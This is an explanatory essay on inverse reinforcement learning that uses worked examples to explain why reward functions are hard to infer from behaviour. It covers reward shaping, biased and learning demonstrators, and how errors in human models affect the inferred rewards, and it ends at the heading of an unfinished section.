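Suppose Alice comes to a fork. The left road leads to the donut shop and the right road to the cafe, and she always eats where she arrives. A donut gives her a reward of 1, the cafe 2, and the turn itself 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right 1.8, so she goes to the cafe 71 per cent of the time. Then roadworks swap the two destinations, and Alice knows it. The table compares her true rewards with two other reward functions that fit her original behaviour exactly.

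| Reward function | Turning left | Turning right | Donut | Cafe | Predicted cafe visits before the roadworks | Predicted cafe visits after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 71% | 71% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.24 | −0.34 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Loves the right turn, hates the cafe | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | −3 | 71% | 0.03% |

The second row is the estimate r = log(policy). It attributes Alice's preference entirely to the turn rather than the lunch, so it predicts that after the roadworks she will still turn right and end up with donuts. The third row makes the same error with much more confidence.

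Both rows are examples of reward shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the behaviour. Pick any number h(s) for each state, and let γ be the discount factor. The shaped reward is

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. This works like a loan. In the third row h is 5 at the cafe and 0 elsewhere, so Alice receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when she turns towards the cafe and pays back 5 when she gets there. Discounting makes the two amounts equal. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short general proof. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, h(s), which leaves the choice probabilities as they were. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity left for such a person once the observer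 knows the dynamics and the discount factor.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the size of the ambiguity by counting. With ten corners and four directions at each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The four choice probabilities at each corner must add up to 1, so only three of them are independent, and the policy supplies only 30 numbers. The ten missing numbers are the values of h, one for each corner.

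Some predictions hold despite the ambiguity. If the roads stay as they were and the cafe hands out a voucher that Alice values at 1, all three reward functions in the table predict that she will go to the cafe 86 per cent of the time, because the loan still cancels when the dynamics are unchanged. Rawat and Rust cite several proofs that some predictions of this kind are safe even when it isn't safe to rely on the rewards themselves. But a machine that acts on Alice's behalf will often change the dynamics. If it can deliver lunch, the right choice depends on whether she wanted the meal or the walk.

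### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

The usual remedy in economics is an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. In a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, and the researcher supplies its cost. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of 0. If 73 per cent of readers who reach the last episode read it, the log-odds are 1, so reading it is worth 1 more than stopping, and therefore 1. The researcher can then work backwards, subtracting the value of what comes later from the value of each earlier choice.

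If stopping is really worth 0.5, because these readers have something better to do, then reading the last episode is worth 1.5 and they make the same choices. In the ten-corner example, an anchor at each corner supplies exactly the ten missing numbers, so some reward function will fit whatever the anchor, and choices in that environment can't test it. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can describe. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions in a new environment. The two views are compatible, since a wrong anchor does harm only if somebody changes the dynamics or treats the number as a measure of what the person wants.

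Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of travel time, distance and hills. This assumption is partly testable, because a model with only a few weights can fail to fit thousands of choice probabilities.

Another restriction is that rewards depend only on where a person is. At the fork, this would mean that Alice cares about the lunch and not the turn, and the observer could correctly infer that she values the cafe 1 more than the donut. Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method that learns a reward function by training it to distinguish expert behaviour from imitations, relies on this restriction to remove the shaping. Kang shows that the method also needs actions with deterministic outcomes, a suitable pattern of connections between states, and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any one of these is missing,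 the ambiguity returns.

The observer also needs to know what the person believes. Suppose nobody told Alice about the roadworks. She turns right 71 per cent of the time, as usual, and ends up at the donut shop. An observer who thinks she knew where the road went will conclude that she prefers donuts. Economists usually rule this out by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities. With enough data, the observer can estimate the true probabilities, but that doesn't show that Alice believes them. Asking her would be a better test. Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices when they already know the reward, as one study of professional tennis servers does.

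The last of the usual assumptions is that the discount factor is known, and researchers often just pick a value. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that choices can reveal the discount factor if people have rational expectations and the rewards meet certain restrictions. Measuring someone's patience this way is therefore only as reliable as those assumptions about their beliefs and rewards.

### Watching the same person in two environments

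The roadworks can also reveal whether Alice cares about the cafe or the turn. Let D be how much more she likes the cafe than the donut, and T how much more she likes turning right than turning left. Her choices before the roadworks show that T + 0.9D = 0.9. If she then switches to the left road and still reaches the cafe 71 per cent of the time, −T + 0.9D = 0.9. The only solution is D = 1 and T = 0, so she prefers the cafe to the donut and doesn't care which way she turns.

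Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer who knows a person's policies in two sufficiently different environments can recover the reward function up to an added constant. Knowing the policies under two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough, but in practice this would probably require finding two people who want the same things and differ only in patience.

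*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to state when two environments are sufficiently different. The method fails if shaping the true reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same false reward function in both. The fork fails in this way because Alice always has lunch, so neither version of the roads shows how much she wants lunch compared with the walk.

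In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a calculation that researchers can do before they observe anyone. They build a matrix from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors. With n states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations.

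They also prove that sometimes no number of environments is enough, because the state includes something the person's actions can't affect, such as the weather. Alice may love or hate rain, but her feelings about it never change what she does because none of her actions affects whether it rains. This is harmless while the weather is outside everyone's control, but it would matter if a machine could offer her a holiday somewhere dry.

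These proofs take the human model as given. Cao and colleagues assume that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which produces the Boltzmann formula, and that the observer knows the size of the bonus. An observer who instead assumed that Alice was anti-rational, with β = −1, would get D = −1 from the same two observations and conclude that she prefers donuts. Observations from two environments can therefore determine the reward function once a human model is assumed, but they don't determine which human model is correct.

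Observations from more than one environment can still expose some bad human models. In the ten-corner example, two environments supply 60 free choice probabilities, and the reward function has only 39 numbers to fit them with, leaving out the constant. If no reward function fits, something is wrong with the assumptions, which could be the human model, the person's supposed beliefs, or the premise that the person wanted the same things in both environments. However, the anti-rational model passes this test whenever the ordinary Boltzmann model does.

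### A biased person in one world, an unbiased person in another

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive what happens to them. They use a multi-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the person has to learn.

Suppose Alice now chooses every day between two food stalls. Lunch is good on half of days at stall A and a quarter of days at stall B. She chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard learning rule. She keeps a belief about how often each stall is good, draws one plausible success rate from each belief, and goes to the stall with the higher draw. She therefore sometimes tries a stall she is unsure about. An app records where she eats but not whether lunch was good.

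A fixed perceptual bias has two parameters. A good lunch seems good to her with probability u, and a bad lunch seems good with probability v. If μ is a stall's true success rate, the rate she experiences is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 1 and v = 0.4, she recognises every good lunch and mistakes 40 per cent of the bad ones for good ones. Stall A seems good on 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 of days, and stall B on 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.55.

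If Alice starts with the same beliefs as an unbiased person in another town, where the stalls really are good on 70 and 55 per cent of days, their choices will follow the same pattern. On the first day, they choose each stall with the same probability. Whichever stall they choose, they have the same chance of recording a good lunch, so their beliefs on the second day have the same distribution. The same is true of every later day. No method of analysing their behaviour can therefore do better than guessing which person is biased. If the app initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to Alice being biased, that probability never changes.

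The bias in this example is fairly harmless, because A still seems better than B. But with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, stall A seems good on 55 per cent of days and stall B on 67.5 per cent, so Alice will settle on B, the worse stall. The app can't distinguish her from someone for whom B really is better. Biechy and colleagues simulated a three-option case with these values, and a trained classifier was right 50.0 per cent of the time.

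The result depends on the app not knowing how good the stalls are. In the simulations, an observer who could also see the outcomes did learn to tell the two types apart. An app with independent reviews of the stalls would be in a similar position if the reviewers didn't share Alice's bias.

### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias is harder to model because what people perceive depends on what they already believe. In Biechy and colleagues' version, people always recognise a success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. The probability that they notice a failure is at most C(1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate they expect, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1, so the probability falls quickly towards zero as m approaches 1.

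Such a person can get stuck. Each lunch that seems good makes Alice more confident in the stall, so she is less likely to notice a bad lunch and less likely to try the other stall. Under a mild condition on her starting beliefs about the alternatives, her daily chance of escape shrinks so fast that, with positive probability, she never escapes. Her regret then grows in proportion to time, whereas an unbiased Thompson sampler's regret grows only logarithmically.

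In one simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had 17 times as much regret as unbiased ones. The starting conditions favoured this mistake, because users initially expected the inferior option to succeed two-thirds of the time and the others only a quarter of the time. By the simulation's formula, they also initially mistook 89 per cent of the inferior option's failures for successes.

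### Forcing a run of failures

Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who can interfere with the outcomes can detect this kind of bias. The observer makes the person choose one option several times in a row, makes every attempt fail, and then watches what the person chooses. An unbiased person learns that the option has become useless and stops choosing it, while a person with strong confirmation bias mistakes the failures for successes and keeps choosing it. If the person is initially confident enough in the option, the observer can make the test's error rate as small as they like by using a long enough run of failures.

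In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify about 95 per cent of users correctly, starting from even odds between the two types. The theoretical guarantee required 260. A gentler version lets people choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced fewer than ten forced failures on average because they soon stopped picking that option.

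The biased users in that simulation were extreme, though. They began by expecting the tested option to succeed five times in six, and with the values of C and p that Biechy and colleagues chose, they would notice only about one failure in 3,600, so a few failures can distinguish such a person from someone who notices them all. Milder biases are harder to detect, and in the simulations, some were too weak to detect within 600 rounds.

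The test also separates only the two types of person that the observer has specified. Someone might return to a failing stall out of habit, out of loyalty to the owner, or because they suspect that somebody is rigging the lunches, and the observer would classify them as biased in each case. The proof assumes that both types want only good lunches, so the test can show only whether the person perceives the outcomes correctly.

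For fixed biases, the same test can be useless. Suppose v = 0 and u = 0.6, so that Alice overlooks 40 per cent of good lunches but recognises every bad one. A forced failure then looks the same to her as to the unbiased person in the other town, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can tell them apart. With u = 1 and v = 0.4, as in the first example, forced failures do make the two differ. After 16 of them, Alice will on average remember about six good lunches, and the unbiased person none. The proof doesn't establish how well an observer could then tell them apart by their choices, and it is not known which interventions would work best for such biases. It is also not known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching, since the proof that watching fails covers only fixed biases.

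Nobody has tried the test on people. Biechy and colleagues think 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes. They suggest studies in which people consent, little is at stake, and the evidence against a person's belief is real.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. What an observer can infer from someone who is still learning depends on how that person improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) covers two cases.

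The first kind of person is a no-regret learner, someone whose average regret per choice falls towards zero over time. This excludes anyone in a confirmation trap, whose average regret never falls to zero. An observer can do almost as well as a no-regret learner by assuming that the learner's latest action in each state is the best one, but can't count on learning anything else. For example, someone who chooses the cafe every day from the start may like only the cafe, or may like every lunch equally. They have zero regret in either case, and the observer can't tell which is true, however long they watch. If the cafe closes, the observer won't know where to send them.

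The second kind of person follows the Boltzmann formula using their own estimates of the rewards, which converge on the truth. This person still chooses worse options occasionally, and the frequency of each choice shows how much they like it. The observer estimates the policy by counting choices, then takes its logarithm. When there is only one state, this logarithm is a good estimate of the reward because no later rewards are mixed into it. With several states, the same method recovers the values of actions, and the problem of shaping remains.

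The Boltzmann learner reveals more because how often they choose a worse option depends on its reward. The observer has to know this, and has to know β. A learner who became good enough to stop making mistakes would reveal only their favourite option. In both cases the learner ends up with the right idea of what is good for them, so the proofs don't cover a bias that practice fails to correct.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

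In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer specify an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes, but not how the mistakes are made. The observer then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within that demonstrator's limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this feasible set or leave it unchanged.

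None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal. In a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the other 19. Kim and colleagues scored the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method based on Boltzmann-like choice, the shortfall hardly dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' most common behaviour as the most rewarding.

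The results depend mostly on the declared limits. Suppose Bob would get 0.7 from the cafe, 0.2 from a donut and 0.1 from a sandwich, but always eats donuts. He loses 0.5 at every lunch. If the observer declares a limit of 0.2, the feasible set excludes the true reward function, while a limit of 1 excludes nothing. The guarantee for demonstrators who are all far from optimal requires that no demonstrator loses more than the declared limit and that some lose almost exactly that much.

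Such limits seem hard to establish, because how much Bob loses by eating donuts depends on what he wants, which the observer is trying to find out. Independent evidence of skill, such as a driver's accident record, could help, but using it requires someone to have already decided what counts as driving well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring how well the learned reward performs.

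Even when the limits are correct, the set still includes a reward function that values everything equally, under which nobody can lose anything. It describes the person who wants nothing, one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate cases. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline that they assume to be much worse, such as acting at random. This is a version of the assumption that people are roughly competent. The method would favour the wrong reward functions for demonstrators who do worse than chance, as Alice does when she prefers the cafe but stops for donuts on seven days out of ten.

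## Proofs about the damage done by a wrong human model

Carol can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 two steps later. She discounts by a factor of 0.5 at each step, so the later reward is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her now, and she takes the 1. A machine that observes her choice has the correct value for the immediate reward but uses a discount factor of 0.9. Her choice then implies that 0.81 times the later reward is less than 1, so the machine infers that the later reward is worth less than about 1.23. If the machine can later give her either that reward or one worth 2, both without delay, it will give her the one worth 2, and she will get 1 less than she could have.

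Here, a better guess at Carol's discount factor gives a better answer. A machine that assumed 0.6 would conclude that the prize is worth less than 2.78, while one that assumed 0.55 would allow any value up to 3.31, a range that includes the true value. Nobody can fully confirm a human model, so it matters whether a nearly right model always leads to nearly right rewards. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to conflict on this question.

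### When a better model gives better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) represents a reward function with one or more numbers, θ, such as the value of Carol's later prize. The machine picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely under its human model. The reward error is the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

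They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. In a given state, this is

D = Σ π\*(a) · log(π\*(a) / π̃(a))

where π\*(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and π̃(a) is the probability that the model gives it. D is 0 if the two agree, and it becomes very large if the person often does things that the model considers nearly impossible. The worst-case divergence is the largest value of D over all states and all reward functions. The average divergence covers only the states that the person visits and only the reward function that the person really has.

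Their Theorem 2 is that a tiny error in the human model can do great damage, even if "tiny" refers to the worst-case divergence. Take any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. Then there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, whose most likely actions are the ones observed, and whose reward the machine gets badly wrong. (The theorem puts the squared error above half of its largest possible value. The proof supports only about a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range can't be further than half the range from the truth.)

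In their example, an action is any number from 0 to 1. People with θ near 1 like high numbers, and people with θ near 0 like low ones. The machine observes one choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. This person's θ is actually near 0, but they overestimate the value of actions in a tiny range around 1, which makes them a billion times more likely to choose those actions than they would otherwise be. If that range is a trillionth wide, the person still picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts.

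Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. They start from the observations and then define a person with a quirk at exactly those actions. The observed action is the most likely one only in the sense that its probability density is highest, and actions right next to it are very unlikely. Anyone who watched this person make thousands of choices would see mostly ordinary behaviour. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions. With only a few possible actions, a small divergence limits how much the probability of any one of them can change.

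Their Theorem 3 gives a guarantee if the human model is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. An action that has become less popular as θ rises therefore can't become more popular again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

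expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The published proof has a gap in its last step, where it drops a term because it assumes the term is a divergence and so can't be negative. The term could be negative, because it averages over the actions the person takes under the true reward, not the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The machine picks the θ at which its model fits best, and the fit at the true θ is worse by at most the average divergence. If the true θ is a distance d from the best one, the curvature makes its fit worse by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² is at most the average divergence, which is the theorem. This argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which the model's designer can check.

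The condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability that the person goes up falls and then rises as θ increases. This happens whenever one action can lead to two different prizes and increasing θ makes one better and the other worse. An observer who sees the person go up can't tell which prize they are after.

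### A bound that needs the missing answer

Carol's case illustrates the guarantee. Suppose she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so she takes the immediate reward with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25)) = 0.56. The machine uses the same formula with its discount factor of 0.9. It infers the value of the later prize, θ, by solving 1 − 0.81θ = 0.25, which gives 0.93 instead of the true value of 3. At the true value, its model would predict that she takes the immediate reward with probability 0.19, and the divergence between the two probabilities is 0.33. If the machine considers only values between 0 and 3, c is about 0.10, and the theorem bounds the error at 2.55. The actual error is 2.07.

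But calculating the 0.33 required knowing that the prize was worth 3. The machine can measure only how well its model fits at the reward it has inferred, and that fit is perfect, because the model predicts 56 per cent and Carol does it 56 per cent of the time. So the divergence in Theorem 3 differs from the prediction error a researcher would normally report, and nobody can measure it without knowing the true reward, which reward learning is supposed to find.

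Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. If the human model has the wrong discount factor, the average divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ\* is the person's. A similar bound covers wrong beliefs about the dynamics. These bounds don't require knowing the true reward, only the size of the mistake, and they shrink to zero as the mistake does. They are very loose, though. If Carol's discount factor were 0.89 and the machine assumed 0.9, the formula would give a bound of about 11, while the actual divergence would be about 0.0002.

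The guarantee also assumes that the person's reward is identifiable, meaning that someone with the correct human model could find it from the data. This assumption rules out the ambiguity that shaping causes. Hong and colleagues admit that it is strong, and make it so that they can study wrong models separately. Within these limits they are optimistic, and reward errors did shrink as the human model improved, both in their simulations and in a game played by ten people.

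### Which wrong models do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask which wrong human models still lead to the right answer. Let f be the machine's model of how a person's reward function determines their policy, and let g be how it actually does. The machine observes the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the person's true reward function, and infers a reward function R such that f(R) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R is equivalent to R\*, for every R\*.

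Three further conditions exclude special cases. The machine must also get an equivalent reward function when its model is correct, f must be able to produce every policy that g can, and f and g must differ.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R\* to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters if the machine can't reach the best policy and has to choose among worse ones. The table gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for three common human models. One of these, the maximum-entropy model, includes a bonus for varied choices and is the model Cao and colleagues use.

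| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None, and in nearly all environments the ranking can be wrong even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Those that make the person act like a maximum-entropy person with a different reward function but the same best policies | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

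The optimal model tolerates no error in predicting a person's actions, because it links each set of best actions to one class of equivalent reward functions. If a person does anything other than what the model predicts for their reward, the machine assigns them to the wrong class.

The Boltzmann model can tolerate some error about how people behave because the machine needs to get only the most frequent action right. A person's lapses can follow any pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every state. Alice doesn't meet this condition because she stops for donuts more often than she reaches the cafe.

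A person who likes variety can also fail it. Suppose one road leads to a cafe worth 1 and another to a square with ten food stalls, each worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus, a maximum-entropy person goes to the square 84 per cent of the time, because having ten options adds log 10 = 2.3 to its value. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the food at the square is better.

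If the person's carelessness has the form the Boltzmann model assumes, a wrong β is harmless in both columns for that model because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

### Nearly right models

These results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate expected that if the assumed discount factor and dynamics were nearly right, the inferred reward would lead to similar behaviour, but left the question for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then proved that this isn't guaranteed.

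The proofs use a metric called STARC to measure the distance between two reward functions. STARC removes everything from each function that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, scales what is left to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically have a distance of 0, and two with opposite rankings have a distance of 1. Almost all pairs have a distance close to 0.5, which means they are roughly unrelated. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies.

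With this metric, they again find an exact condition. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models lead to an error of at most ε if and only if the person acts as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their own. Carol acts like a patient person whose later prize is worth 0.93. An observer has to know her real reward to decide whether that is close enough to it, so this condition is no easier to check than the one in Theorem 3.

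Even if the assumed human model always produces nearly the same policy as the real one, the inferred reward can be far from the truth. Skalse and Abate prove that it is sure to be close only if very different reward functions always produce noticeably different policies. No continuous human model has this property when the set of possible rewards is unrestricted. For example, suppose a cake-lover has rewards of 0.01 for cake and −0.01 for salad, and a salad-lover has the opposite. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the cake-lover picks cake 50.5 per cent of the time and the salad-lover picks it 49.5 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other, although the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. Even with a perfect model, an observer would need to see about 10,000 choices to tell them apart with much confidence.

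Such people barely care what they eat. In a longer version of their work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that the proof shows a problem only for reward functions close to zero, which may be unlikely. Requiring the reward numbers to be large doesn't help, because large numbers can cancel out and leave only a faint preference. Requiring a minimum strength of preference does help in the lunch example. If everyone's rewards for cake and salad differ by at least 1, cake-lovers choose cake at least 73 per cent of the time and salad-lovers at most 27 per cent, so an error of one percentage point can't make one group look like the other.

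Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no error bound below 0.5 holds for every reward function. This result applies to all three standard models in any environment where actions make a difference.

The cause is reward shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out at only one discount factor. Suppose Ann and Ben can walk home directly or through a park, which takes one step longer. Ann gets 1 for the direct route and nothing for the other. Ben gets the same, plus 900 for entering the park and −1,000 for leaving it. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so from the start of the park the −1,000 counts as −900, and Ben's extra rewards cancel. They both take the direct route 73 per cent of the time. To a machine that discounts by 0.89, however, Ben's reward function would make the park worth 900 − 890 = 10, so the machine would send him through it. Ann's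 best route would still be the direct one. Since the two behave identically, the machine draws the same conclusion about both and must be wrong about at least one of them. If the discount factors differed by only 0.0001, extra rewards a hundred times larger would have the same effect.

The limit of 0.5 comes from pairs like this one, which rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders. The two are about 1 apart, so any single answer must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. Everitt and colleagues' regret bound uses the same reasoning. Planning with Ben's own discount factor of 0.9 wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine would then have to choose among reward functions whose loans cancel at 0.89 but not at 0.9.

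A similar problem arises if the machine is slightly wrong about the dynamics, meaning what actions lead to. Suppose a cafe is open on half of days. One person gets 100 from finding it open and −98 from finding it shut, and another gets −98 from finding it open and 100 from finding it shut. The trip is worth 1 on average to each of them, so they behave alike. A machine that thinks the cafe is open on 51 per cent of days would value the trip at 2.98 under the first person's reward function and −0.98 under the second's. By those estimates, it should send the first person to the cafe and keep the second at home, but it can't tell from their behaviour which is which.

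In practice, a machine will rarely have exactly the right parameter values for its human model. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and they conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations may be prohibitively difficult. They also prove that even a machine with a perfect human model can infer a reward function that is as wrong as possible when used with a different discount factor or different dynamics, so part of the difficulty does not come from the human model.

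Limiting the set of possible rewards can remove these counterexamples. Nobody like Ben can appear in Carol's case because the machine has only one unknown, the value of the later prize, so a better guess at her discount factor steadily improved the answer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a wrong discount factor may not matter if the reward is known to come from only one kind of step. But the true reward has to be in the set. If Carol also enjoys looking forward to a prize, or hates the suspense, the machine's single number can't represent what she wants.

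### Mistaking what the person could have done

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

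The list of options matters because the Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all of them. Suppose Dan wants to spend as little as possible on lunch. He knows of two places, which charge €12 and €11, and always chooses the cheaper one. The machine's model wrongly lists his options as €11, €8 and €5. It has two hypotheses, that each euro a lunch costs is worth −0.2 to him or +0.2. He would pick the €11 lunch 16 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 54 per cent under the second. Each lunch therefore multiplies the odds that he likes paying more by 3.3, and ten lunches multiply them by more than 100,000. With the correct list, each lunch would have been slight evidence that he likes to save money.

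This is the worst of the five kinds of mistake that Freedman and colleagues distinguish. The best option is on the machine's list but not the person's, and the person has other options that are missing from the machine's list. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the machine's list, so the machine updates towards the opposite of the true reward. If the machine's list had also included the €12 place, Dan's choice would have counted as passing up something even more expensive. The machine would still have favoured the wrong hypothesis, but by 2.3 to 1 per lunch instead of 3.3 to 1.

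Simulations compared the five kinds of mistake, with 24 pairs of option lists for each. Each simulated person showed a robot the best path they could think of across a grid with lava and a goal, and the robot inferred the person's rewards from that path. Regret here means the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the correct list, so it can be negative.

| Where the best option is | How the machine's list compares with the person's | Mean regret |
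| --- | --- | --- |
| On both lists | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Includes all of the person's options and more | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only on the machine's list | Includes all of the person's options and more | 0.23 |
| Only on the machine's list | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for all five, so most mistakes about the options did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

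The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists. The machine's loss from mistaking the first list for the second then equals its gain from the reverse mistake, so if both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. Real mistakes about people's options probably aren't balanced. People tend to overlook things for a reason, such as dull packaging, and a machine that knows every product in the shop will always err in the same direction.

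Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the machine a generous list of the options a person might be choosing from, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But the robot in the peanut example already had a longer list than the shopper and still drew the wrong conclusion. If a person picks something that isn't on the list, the machine can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. This check doesn't help with Dan, because the place missing from the machine's list is the one he always rejects.

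### What counts as a small error

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible because they measure errors differently. Suppose the machine mistakes the salad-lover with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the corresponding cake-lover. It infers that the difference between the two rewards, θ, is 0.02 when it is really −0.02. Hong and colleagues would count this as a squared error of 0.0016, which is tiny. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because the machine has the person's preferences backwards. If the machine serves cake, the person loses 0.02, which is a small amount but the most they could lose in this choice.

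The same is true of Ben if we limit the size of rewards, as Hong and colleagues do. With a limit of 10, we have to shrink his rewards to 0.01 for the direct route, 9 for entering the park and −10 for leaving it. A machine that discounts by 0.89 would still prefer the wrong route for one of the two walkers, but the most either can lose is 0.09. This loss shrinks with the error in the discount factor, even though the machine may still get the order of somebody's preferences wrong.

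The theorems also cover different sets of people. Hong and colleagues bound the error for one person with one true reward, and their identifiability assumption excludes pairs like Ann and Ben. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single far-fetched person is enough to violate it. They don't show that large errors are common, and they say that a model could fail their test and still work for most reward functions. To find out how often it would work, researchers would need to know which reward functions people are likely to have.

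Dan's case fits neither picture of a small error. At his true reward, the machine's model gives his usual choice a probability of only 16 per cent. That is a divergence of 1.8, more than five times as large as in Carol's case. It arises because Dan hasn't heard of two cheap restaurants, which sounds like a minor detail. We therefore can't judge whether an error in a human model is small by how minor it seems.

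Even a small error in θ can be harmful. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward rather than the loss from acting on it, because some environments greatly amplify small errors. Suppose a shopper slightly dislikes extra packaging, with a reward of −0.01 per parcel, and the machine infers +0.01. This hardly matters for a single order. But if the machine places a million orders and chooses extra packaging each time, the shopper loses 10,000 in total reward.

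## Tests by predicting behaviour

Researchers most often check a human model by testing how well it predicts choices they held back when fitting it. The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave each held-back choice, average the natural logarithms and reverse the sign. Lower scores are better. A model that gives every actual choice a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, while guessing between two options scores 0.69.

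A good score confirms that Alice's pattern continues if the researchers held back some of her lunches, or that the model works for people outside its data if they held back other people's lunches. Either way, it shows that the model hasn't just memorised chance patterns in its data.

### Hidden variables

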